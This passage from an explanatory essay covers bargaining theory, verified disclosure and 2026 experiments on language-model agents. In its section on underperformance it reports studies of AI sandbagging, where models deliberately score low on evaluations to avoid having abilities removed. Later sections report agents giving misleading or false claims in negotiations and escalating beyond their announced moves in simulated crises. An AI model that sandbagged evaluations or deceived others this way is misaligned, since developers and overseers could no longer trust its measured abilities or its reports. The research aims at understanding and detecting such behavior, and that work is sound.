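Baliga and Sjöström interpret Saddam Hussein's policy in the late 1990s as this kind of deterrence. He no longer had weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States invaded in 2003 anyway. An agent on the cluster could likewise refuse an audit instead of buying more capacity, and AI laboratories face a similar choice. The model supports such ambiguity only if openly showing strength would alarm the rival.

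### Can AI systems underperform on purpose?

Slantchev calls the feint "sandbagging", and AI researchers use the same word when a system deliberately scores below its ability on a test. *AI Sandbagging* (2024), by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, showed that leading language models of the time could score much lower on questions about dangerous knowledge while largely keeping their scores on general ones. The researchers had instructed the models to do this, so the result doesn't show that they would do it on their own.

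In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues let models find out that a high score would lead to the removal of the ability being tested. Without being told to underperform, several models scored clearly lower than they did when a high score had no bad consequence. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested newer OpenAI models for several kinds of covert behavior, including deliberate underperformance. Training against such behavior made it much rarer but did not eliminate it. The trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

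In these experiments the models hid their ability from an evaluator that might restrict or retrain them after seeing what they could do, but would not fight them. Their incentive was therefore closer to the ratchet effect than to a military feint. Hiding strength from a rival requires a different judgment, because B would have to know its own strength, estimate how well A could prepare, and compare the loss with what it would give up by fighting. A model may be bad at this calculation even if it can fail a test on purpose.

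The two cases also differ in who is deceived. An owner may want its agent to hide a scheduler flaw from a competitor, and may even tell it to. A model that underperforms on an evaluation often misleads its own developer, although a developer that wanted to avoid regulation could also arrange a low score.

Evaluators have better ways to uncover hidden ability than a rival does, though these are far from perfect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, one team prepared models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Observing behavior alone failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on the task restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had underperformed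 on purpose. A rival on the cluster cannot retrain B, so it would usually have only B's behavior to judge by.

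## Can verified disclosure replace costly tests?

If A can only watch B's behavior, it has to test B, and tests waste resources and can mislead. B could spare them both these tests by proving its strength in a way that a weak B could not fake.

### Why silence becomes an admission

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that being able to prove something can be enough to lead someone to disclose it. Suppose B is equally likely to be weak, moderate or strong, and would win a fight against A with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 respectively. If A knows B's type and they split equally what they save by not fighting, B's share equals its chance of winning.

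If no type disclosed anything, A would treat a silent B as average and offer 0.5. A strong B would therefore prove its strength to get 0.7. A would then know that a silent B is weak or moderate and would offer only 0.4, so a moderate B would also prove its strength to get 0.5. Only a weak B would stay silent, and A would offer it 0.3. This process is called *unraveling*. In the running example, which has only two types, it prevents every fight and saves 0.1 on average.

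If A makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, strong B again gains nothing by convincing A, so A would have to offer slightly more than 0.6 to any B that shows proof. A would still benefit, since each fight it avoids is worth 0.2 to it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, review economists' findings on what can stop unraveling. One obstacle is the cost of disclosure. Under an equal split, strong B gains only 0.1 by convincing A of its strength, so it will not pay more than that for an audit.

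Another obstacle is that A may not know whether B can prove its strength. Suppose half of strong agents cannot, perhaps because their owners' contracts forbid an audit. A silent B is then strong with probability 1/3. A still does best to treat it as weak, and the strong agents without proof refuse and fight. The risk of a fight falls from 50 to 25 percent instead of to zero.

Disclosure can also fail when it is free and everyone knows it is possible. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the same work, gives the example of an auction where both bidders pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins. Two firms in this auction may each keep quiet about how much they value the prize. If valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects a profit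 of 0.32. If both firms revealed their valuations on condition that the firm with the lower valuation bid nothing and the other bid a token amount, the same firm would expect nearly 0.64.

They also cite a condition that guarantees unraveling: no group of types can form a circle in which each would like to pass for the next. The running example meets this condition because weak B wants to pass for strong, but strong B does not want to pass for weak. When a strong agent gains by feigning weakness, as in the previous section, the two types form such a circle and unraveling is no longer guaranteed.

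### A proof that exposes a weak point

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, country A offers country B a share of some territory, and B can accept or go to war. B knows whether its army is weak or strong. It also has a weak point in one of two places, and A does not know which. If B lets inspectors in to verify its army's strength, they will also find the weak point.

In the running example, suppose a strike on the weak point would gain A 0.05 and lower B's payoff by 0.15, while a strike on the wrong place would lower A's payoff by 0.1. A would not strike blindly. If a strong B lets the inspectors in, A offers 0.6 and then strikes the weak point, which leaves B with 0.45. B gets 0.6 by keeping the inspectors out and fighting, so it keeps them out. Even if A and B split the savings equally, B would get only 0.55 by disclosing.

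If B could show its army without showing the weak point, ordinary unraveling would solve the problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton think advanced AI systems may often lack this option, because proof might require sharing source code or all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separated parts.

Under *conditional disclosure*, B reveals everything only if A has bound itself not to strike and to give B a share equal to B's chance of winning. Strong B then gets 0.7, weak B gets 0.3, and there is no war. A expects 0.5, the same as it would get by making a low offer and risking war, so B receives the whole gain from avoiding war. Slightly smaller shares for B would leave both better off than the low offer would.

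### Devices that disclose on condition

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's formal model, each player submits a *commitment device*, a binding rule that can examine the other players' devices. Player *i*'s device contains a disclosure rule *y*, which determines which other players learn *i*'s type, and a response rule *r*, which determines *i*'s action. Players can withhold their types but cannot fake them.

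Let *d*\* be the set of devices the players are supposed to use, and let *μ*(*t*) be the agreed actions when the players' types are *t*. The rules are:

- *yᵢⱼ* = 1 (reveal to *j*) if *j* uses its device in *d*\*, and 0 otherwise
- *rᵢ* = *μᵢ*(*t*) if every other player uses its device in *d*\*, and the punishment *τᵢ* otherwise

Although each player's choice depends on everyone else's, these rules avoid circularity by checking which device another player has submitted, not what that device will decide.

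The main result is a *folk theorem*, the usual name for a theorem that describes every payoff an equilibrium can produce. Here a set of payoffs *x* is possible in equilibrium exactly when some joint plan of action would produce it and, for every player *j*, the others have a punishment *τ₋ⱼ* such that

*xⱼ*(*tⱼ*) ≥ max over *aⱼ* of E[*uⱼ*(*t*, *aⱼ*, *τ₋ⱼ*(*t₋ⱼ*))], for every type *tⱼ*.

Here *aⱼ* is *j*'s action, *uⱼ* is its payoff, and E averages over the other players' types *t₋ⱼ*. In words, each type of each player must get at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and it did not know their types.

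In the running example, the punishment can be a fight. Peace is then possible under any division that gives strong B at least 0.6, weak B at least 0.2, and A at least 0.4 on average. Without verification, weak B would claim to be strong, and by Fey and Ramsay's result, no voluntary procedure can guarantee peace if B is strong with probability below one half. Conditional disclosure makes peace possible at any probability. For example, if strong B gets 0.65 and weak B gets 0.25, both sides do better than by fighting, whichever type B is.

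Players can punish a deviator without revealing anything to it. If A submits a device that leaves out the promise not to strike, B's device reveals nothing and refuses A's offer, and A has to fight without knowing B's strength or its weak point. If B deviates, A can punish it without knowing its type, because the inequality holds for every type. When there are more than two players, those that comply reveal their types to one another so they can coordinate, but not to the deviator.

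The theorem does not determine which of the many possible splits the players will choose. Two agents could both have conditional devices and still fail to agree because their devices require different splits.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs could serve as the devices. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. One program for this game cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program. However, it also defects against a program that behaves the same way but has different source code.

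Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version is more flexible. With a small probability *ε* the program cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Without the random cooperation, two such programs could simulate each other forever.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this program to private information. Before it acts, their program simulates the others to check whether they would disclose their types and carry out the agreed deal. If they would, it does its part, and if not, it punishes them. It discloses to another player only if that player would disclose in return and would either keep the deal or help punish someone who broke it. At each level of simulation, a shared random signal determines whether all the programs cooperate without further checks. A program cannot detect which level it is on, so a dishonest one cannot behave well in simulations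 and then break the deal when it acts for real.

The unconditional cooperation lets a player gain a little by deviating, but never more than *ū*((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1), where *ū* is the largest payoff in the game. If *ū* is 1 and *ε* is 0.01, that limit is about 0.02. But the simulations are sure to stop only after two successive levels that both call for unconditional cooperation, which takes about 10,000 levels on average at that *ε*. The number of simulations multiplies at every level, so unless the programs can reuse earlier results, nobody could run them in practice.

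The construction requires a rival to read an agent's commitments and know that they bind it. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present AI system or human institution is transparent enough for that. A neural network's commitments, if it has any, are implicit in its parameters. Agents trained by different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. Sharing an agent's code could also reveal the information that the agent meant to disclose only under certain conditions.

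DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two remedies for the last problem. Developers could keep the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information, or the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other in full and report only what their devices had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

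### Is the inspected copy the real agent?

B could hand over a docile copy and keep a different version for the fight. A digital signature does not prevent this, since it shows who supplied the copy but not which program B will run later. A better answer is to run the agent on a machine that a trusted party controls, or on hardware that can certify what it is running. But even a genuine copy gives little information about how many other copies B has or how much computing capacity it can rent, and those may decide who wins on the cluster.

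Predicting what a complex agent would do may also take more computation than its rival has. For commitments, B can avoid this by delegating the dispute to a short program that A can check completely. Strength is harder to verify, because no short program sums up how B would perform in a fight. The two sides could rehearse the fight in a sealed copy of the scheduler, where neither loses capacity if it goes badly, but the rehearsal would be as noisy as any other test.

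The hardest objection to answer is that an agent may have to make its demands before the tools for verification are ready. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni drops the assumptions that agents commit simultaneously, can verify each other's source code and end up in equilibrium. An agent in this model can make partial commitments early and leave the rest until it knows more, so it could bind itself now to disclose once inspection becomes possible. But its rival may commit to a high demand in the meantime. DiGiovanni does not expect private information to change which remedies for conflict are most promising, but he leaves it out of the model, so it is an open question whether conditional disclosure still works under these looser assumptions.

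### When the ability to disclose does harm

Unraveling can also hurt the side that can disclose. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI that advises a defender when an attacker may also hear the advice. In one of their games, the defender is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the attacker chooses how hard to attack.

| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
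|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender then gets 2 whatever its type.

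Now there is also an AI that knows the defender's type, can prove it publicly, and wants to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. If the defender is weak, the AI stays silent. The attacker knows the AI would have proved strength, so it takes the silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. On average the defender gets −3.5, much worse than the 2 it would get without the AI.

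The AI cannot fix this by deciding to keep quiet, because once it sees that the defender is strong, it does better to speak. It would have to commit to silence before learning whether the defender is strong. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which the AI's private advice lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2, because the attacker knows the AI is advising the defender and changes its plan.

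These examples prove that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. The large loss here depends on the weak defender losing 12 if exposed while the strong one gains only 1. A smaller loss occurs in the running example if A makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and is 90 percent sure that B is strong. Without proof, A offers B 0.6 whether B is strong or weak, so there are no fights for proof to prevent. If proof is possible, A can offer 0.61 if B shows it and 0.2 if B does not, which lowers B's average payoff from 0.6 to 0.569.

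Conditional disclosure would reverse the result in the attack game. Suppose the AI reveals the defender's type only if the attacker has bound itself to leave a strong defender alone and launch no more than a minor attack on a weak one. The defender then gets 2.5 on average and the attacker gets 2, both more than they got without the AI. The harm comes from letting the attacker use the information however it likes.

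### Examiners, secure hardware and forgetting

A trusted third party is the oldest substitute for conditional devices. An examiner could test B, tell A only whether B is weak or strong, and keep the scheduler flaw secret. Specialist evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute already test AI models, but a test for dangerous knowledge is poor evidence of who would win a fight over a scheduler. An examiner can more easily certify that B has an ability than that B lacks one, since B may underperform on purpose. This is less of a problem because the strong type is the one with a reason to seek a certificate.

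B must also trust the examiner with its secret. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for inventors, who must show an idea to sell it but may get nothing once they have. The paper cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, in which many partnerships apparently never formed because the founders feared imitation. Confidentiality agreements help, but someone has to detect a breach and prove it in court.

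Their alternative is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware can issue an *attestation*, which certifies what program it is running. The inventor's agent and the investor's agent bargain inside it. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together; if not, it deletes everything. On the cluster, B's agent could show the flaw to A's agent inside the hardware, which would release only the agreed split.

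Real hardware is not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers, *k* of which would have to collude to read it. If each breach has an independent chance *p* of being discovered and the penalty is *C*, the secret is safe as long as it is worth no more than

*k*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)*C* / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

One line of their derivation uses a different detection probability, but this is the threshold they state. With three providers and a 50% chance of discovering each breach, the secret can be worth up to 21 times the penalty. This figure assumes independence, which a design flaw shared by all the processors would undermine.

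The hardware is already on sale. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) reports that protected processing on a recent generation of Nvidia chips reduces performance by no more than 7 percent. It also notes that researchers have extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by observing side effects such as timing and memory access patterns.

The agents may be more likely to fail than the hardware. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) ran 2,000 trials in which they asked ten language models to play an inventor's agent answering a buyer's questions. Another model scored how much they disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

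| What the model learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| Not secure | 0.303 |
| Secure, with no proof | 0.445 |
| Secure, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| Secure, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

A passed attestation added little on average because the models reacted so differently. Seven disclosed more than they did on an unsupported claim of security, and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. All ten disclosed less when the attestation failed. The models never ran inside real secure hardware, so the experiment measures their response to evidence about security, not security itself. The results are still a warning to B's owner, because an unsupported claim was enough to make the models disclose more. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park found that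 models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate confidentially in this way.

Schlegel and Sun study what agents could gain by committing to forget. In one of their examples, two countries let each other's generals inspect all their weapons and negotiate, and the generals then forget what they saw, so neither side can use the inspection to plan a surprise attack. Forgetting can also replace a promise, such as the one the cluster's operator could not make in the ratchet example. In another of their examples, a shopkeeper who remembers that a customer paid on the first day raises the price on the second. This makes the customer less willing to buy on the first day, and the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average, compared with 0.5 for a shopkeeper who forgets.

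This work is theoretical, and software can forget convincingly only if nobody has kept a copy, which again requires secure hardware. The outcome can also reveal what the agent forgot. If A leaves the inspection committed to giving B 0.65, A can infer that B is strong and start looking for the flaw before next month's negotiation.

### Cryptographic proofs of performance

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets B convince A that a statement is true without revealing why. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses one to prove that a model gets a certain score on a public test while keeping its weights, the numbers it learned in training, hidden. B first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, so it cannot swap them later in the proof. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes similar certificates for a model's accuracy or fairness on a given test set.

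Until recently, these proofs were very slow for language models. According to *DiFR* (2025), a 2024 system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to commit to it. *Sable* (2026) reports proving 40 to 64 times faster, after adjusting for model size and text length, though part of the gain comes from faster hardware. At that rate, a proof covering 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) takes roughly 15 to 25 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters. Sable proves that the computation was correct but does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, a rival system, hides them and runs at a similar speed per active parameter.

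*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that commits to a model's whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method provides less certainty because it relies on an assumption about how models' internal computations differ, instead of standard cryptographic assumptions.

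*Beyond Training* (2026) still classifies zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs as needing more research, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. Their overhead is too high for everyday use of the largest models. That overhead matters less for B, which needs only one proof before a dispute and could spend an hour on it.

The more serious limit is that such a proof shows only that B has a model with a certain score, which may not reflect B's strength in a fight. As with a task solved in public, the test may measure the wrong ability, or B may have seen the answers before. B may also use a different model in the fight, or have too little computing capacity to run this one at scale.

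Instead, if both sides accept a public copy of the scheduler, B could in principle prove that it knows a series of requests that would win it most of the capacity, without revealing the requests. B could then show its strength without exposing its weak point, which the country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example could not do. But A would still learn that the scheduler has a flaw, and might replace the whole scheduler without knowing what the flaw was.

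## What do today's AI agents do with private information?

The theory so far describes agents that work out their best move. A language model may not do this, because it produces offers and messages from patterns it learned in training. In 2026 researchers tested language-model agents in bargaining, simple conflict games and a simulated nuclear crisis.

### Signaling against an exact benchmark

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) have language models play a bargaining game with a known equilibrium. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units the buyer will order and the total price. Only the buyer knows whether demand from its customers is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller considers both equally likely. The two players take turns making offers, with messages attached, for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

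A low-demand buyer is in roughly the same position as strong B in the running example. The seller would ask less of this buyer if it knew that demand was low, and a high-demand buyer gains by pretending to have low demand. A small order can show that demand is low, because a high-demand buyer would lose more sales by placing one.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, played 9,840 negotiations. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The study classified the buyers' reasoning in each turn and averaged the results over negotiations. The signaling rate was 64.7 percent for low-demand buyers and 21.9 percent for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand ones at a rate of 13.8 percent, and low-demand buyers tried the reverse at a rate of 1.3 percent.

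The types that should signal and bluff therefore did so more often, but they bluffed at the wrong times. In equilibrium, high-demand buyers have the most reason to bluff when they are impatient, but the models bluffed least then. The models did worse as sellers. A seller that opens the talks should make an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, much as A offers 0.2 in the running example. The models opened with 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the two types' demand.

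The models negotiated for 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They still reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time. But if payoffs shrink with each round at the rates given in the prompts, the agents kept only 66 percent of the possible value, compared with 96 percent in equilibrium. They also split the gains more evenly than in equilibrium. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyer got 40 percent of the gains instead of about 13 percent. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, the buyer got 71 percent instead of 91 percent.

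The buyer's private information in this game is the value of a deal. Both types of buyer get nothing without a deal, so neither can profit from a fight as strong B can. The signaling rates also come from the models' written reasoning, which may not be what produced their offers.

### Misleading a rival without gaining from it

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) looked more closely at honesty. A buyer and a seller haggle over a cheap item such as a bag of rice, each with a limit price beyond which it should not trade. In each of up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously name a price and send a message. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In some trials both agents know both limits, in others only the buyer or only the seller does, and in the rest each knows only its own.

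Five models each played 320 trials: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Another copy of GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of the better-informed agent from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest). Average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, close to the rating for claims that are misleading but technically true. In one trial, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price".

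The misleading claims did not benefit the agents that made them. When only one agent knew both limits, it should have captured most of the gains from trade, but its uninformed rival took between 58 and 70 percent. The informed agent tended to move towards an ambitious opening price from its rival.

This in effect tests how much a free and perfect probe helps a language model. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 47 percent of the gains. When only the seller learned the other side's limit, its share fell to 29 percent. All five models lost share in both roles, by between 6 and 21 percentage points. In theory, knowing B's type is worth 0.1 to A, but an agent like these might pay for a probe and then make a worse bargain with the result.

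*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of bargaining over several issues at once, finds a similar gap. Agents often work out a partner's preferences early and accurately, but do not use them to trade one concession for another. Opening offers and a habit of accommodating the latest request shape the outcome more than this knowledge does.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train agents on their bargaining profits, the agents struck better deals and became less honest. Training both sides together produced aggressive bargaining that favored the seller and left the two with less in total than the untrained agents. An owner that trains its agent only on profit may therefore get one that exploits private information better but is less honest. The untrained agents bargained over ten cheap goods, with limits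 that always left room for a deal, so their results don't show how the agents behave when a strong party would rather fight.

### Varying how much one side knows

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the informed side did better when a supplier with a secret cost bargained with a purchaser that had a secret spending limit. The cost and the spending limit were 80 apart in every negotiation. The supplier received no extra information, a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, or the purchaser's exact limit.

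The supplier's share of the gains was highest when it knew the limit, at 0.56 for one pair of prices and 0.68 for the other. One possible reason this differs from the haggling over rice is that this supplier spoke first in every round, so it could set the opening price. More information did not always help. A vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share with one pair of prices and raised it with the other. With confirmed urgency, the two sides almost never reached agreement in one of the two cases.

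The experiment is far too small to settle any of this. Each of the eight configurations had three runs, so a collapse in agreement reflects only a few failed negotiations. According to a caption in the paper, the data also do not establish which groups of runs correspond to which labeled conditions.

A second experiment by Huang and colleagues tests cheap talk between agents whose interests mostly agree. One drone sees a map of valuable and hazardous cells and reports the values to a second drone that cannot see the map. Each drone is to maximize the team's score first and its own second. Over eight runs, 72 of the informed drone's 128 reports were false.

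In the first round of one run, two of the available cells were worth 2 and 1. The informed drone reported them as 0 and 2. Its partner went to the cell worth 1, and the informed drone took the one worth 2. The team lost nothing, since those two cells were the best choice anyway, but the false report decided who got the better one. The setup made lying useful and safe, because the informed drone could take the better cell only by moving second and its partner could not check its reports.

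### What stronger agents take from weaker ones

If more capable models bargain better, an agent's general capability is part of its strength. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Up to ten agents divided items, negotiated a treaty or decided how to spend a shared budget. The researchers measured each model's capability by its rating on LMArena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

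More capable agents made the group's deals more efficient and also extracted more from weaker agents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. Gaps in capability destabilized treaty bargaining less than they did the other two games. Giving a model more computation for reasoning did not reliably improve its bargaining.

A rival that judges a model by its general capability may overestimate how well it bargains, though. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 did get more of the gains, with 65 percent as the seller and 52 percent as the buyer. But Qwen3-Max, the most capable of the Alibaba models they tested, got only 27 percent when it sold to the leading models of the other two companies.

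Zhang and colleagues varied the agents' capability, their number and the degree of competition. They did not set out to vary what an agent knows about its own capability or lets a rival find out, so the results show how much an agent gains from being strong, but not how it or its rivals learn how strong it is.

### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model announced a move and privately chose its real one, which could be different. The moves ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

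| Model | How often its action matched its signal | How the two differed | Rivals rated its signals highly credible | Rivals rated its signals not credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | Reliable at low stakes, but often went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | Often announced more than it did | 52% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | Went further than announced at every level | 21% | 21% |

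Claude Sonnet 4's signals matched its actions 84 percent of the time at low stakes. At the middle level of escalation, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Rivals kept rating it about as credible as GPT-5.2, so its honesty at low stakes seems to have led them to trust its dishonest signals at higher stakes.

This mainly measures intentions and resolve. A model that announces a limited strike and then launches a bigger one misleads its rival about its plans but reveals nothing about its chance of winning. No player in the game could spend resources to find that out.

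Payne's most dramatic example of deception is also weaker than it looks. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and on the 18th it announced a serious escalation but did very little. Gemini expected it to stay below the nuclear threshold on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 launched an expanded nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the simulation then turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint may have misled Gemini, but it had announced exactly this campaign that same turn.

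GPT-5.2 won 75 percent of its games with a deadline and none of those without one. Deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which made the settlements that bargaining theory studies unlikely.

### What cheap talk changes

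In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) paired small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) in four simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models played 19,200 repeated games of ten rounds each. Without messages, agents switched between their two actions from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time. When each agent could first send a non-binding one-sentence message, the rate fell to 18.9 percent, and both players more often chose the action that was best for them jointly.

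Most of the fall in switching came from Qwen and Granite, which had switched in more than 90 percent of rounds without messages, usually back and forth. Messages made the other two models only a little steadier. Since both players knew all the payoffs and neither had a type to reveal, the result is not evidence about whether a rival can believe a claim about strength.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied conflict more directly. In each period two agents choose whether to attack, and the game ends as soon as one does. An agent does best if it attacks a peaceful rival and worst if it is attacked while peaceful. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini played 320 games across four conditions. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, 42.5 percent of those where the agents could send public messages, 81.3 percent of those with three agents, and all of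 those where the agents knew which period would be the last.

The agents seem to have attacked less when they could exchange messages because they knew they would be able to talk, or because of some other difference in the prompt. What they told each other seems to have had hardly any effect, although Chupilkin attributes the drop to signaling and reciprocity. An agent could read a rival's message only in the period after the rival sent it. The 34 wars in the message condition came after an average of 0.03 peaceful periods, so nearly all of them began in the first period, before anyone had read anything. The difference from the basic games also arose in that period.

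### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the leading models in most of these experiments. Liang and Xu, Payne, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues all used GPT-5.2, which has had several successors. Payne also used Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model than the Sonnet 4.6 in the rice-haggling experiment. The four small models in the cheap-talk study were never near the frontier.

The haggling results show no clear trend of newer models exploiting private information better. GPT-5.5 lost less to its uninformed rival than GPT-5.2 did when only the seller knew both limits, but more when only the buyer knew them.

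*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) tested five later models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 Max Prime, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its system builds or alters games to bring out a chosen behavior, and each model played each of 204 scenarios three times. Models attempted sustained deception in 54.8 percent of the episodes designed to elicit it, and exploitation, meaning the use of loopholes in the rules, in 30.3 percent of the episodes designed for that. Both figures include failed attempts.

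The scenarios give the models a reason to deceive, so these rates don't estimate how often they deceive in ordinary use. In the games that Gu and colleagues could match with a version lacking the added incentive, adding the incentive raised the rate of attempts by only 10.9 percent on average across six behaviors. This suggests the models would attempt much of this behavior in competitive games anyway. It doesn't show whether they would deceive a rival about strength at the moments when doing so would help them.

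### The missing experiment

None of these experiments both gives an agent private information about its own strength and lets a rival pay to test that strength. No closer experiment is known as of October 2026, and Chupilkin lists unequal information among the extensions left for future work.

The running example would need few changes to serve as an experiment. The prize is 100 credits, and a fight costs each agent 10. A random draw determines whether B is weak or strong, and only B sees the result. A may buy a test of B, then makes one offer. If B refuses, a second draw decides the fight, using B's true odds of winning. Because a model might refuse an offer that only equals its expected payoff from fighting, A's two sensible offers become 21 and 61.

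| Condition | What theory predicts | Games that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|
| No messages or tests | A offers 21, and only weak B accepts | 50% |
| B can send a message | The same, whatever B claims | 50% |
| A perfect test costs 5 credits | A buys it and offers 21 or 61 | 0% |
| A perfect test costs 15 credits | A does not buy it and offers 21 | 50% |
| The test is free, but weak B can fool it for 10 credits | Half of weak agents cheat, and A usually distrusts a strong result | About 37.5% |

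An experiment would need about 250 independent games in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 37.5 percent at the usual level of statistical significance, so three or even twenty runs would be too few.

The existing results suggest where models would go wrong. If A offered 50 out of a habit of splitting evenly, strong B should still refuse, because it expects 60 from a fight, and weak B would have accepted 21. A would then expect 35 credits instead of the 49.5 it gets by offering 21, with just as many fights. If strong B accepted 50 out of a general readiness to agree, they would avoid a fight, but only through a mistake by B that training on profit might remove.

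Changing the starting odds that B is strong would help show whether agents buy tests to avoid fights or to earn more. If B is strong nine times in ten, A should offer 61, and nobody fights even without a test. The test is still worth 4 credits to A because it can reveal a weak B, who would accept less. An agent that buys the test for 2 credits in this case is therefore trying to earn more by offering a weak B less.

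A further condition could hide B's strength from B as well and let B buy a secret test of it. If B's chance of winning lies anywhere between 35 and 65 percent, as in the section on secret probing, theory predicts fights in a third of games when the test costs 1 credit and in none when it costs 4. A model that bought the test at 4 credits out of general caution would bring back the fights that the higher price should prevent.

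Stating the odds in the prompt would show whether agents reason well about strength, but deployed agents are rarely told their odds. A second version could give B either a good or a poor tool for winning capacity on a simulated scheduler, and let the agents compete when they fail to agree. Both tools would be measured over many fights beforehand. B would then have to judge its own strength, and A's test would have to measure B's actual strength. Comparing the two versions would show whether agents that get the arithmetic right can also recognize when they are the stronger side.

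## How could probing among deployed agents be exploited or deterred?

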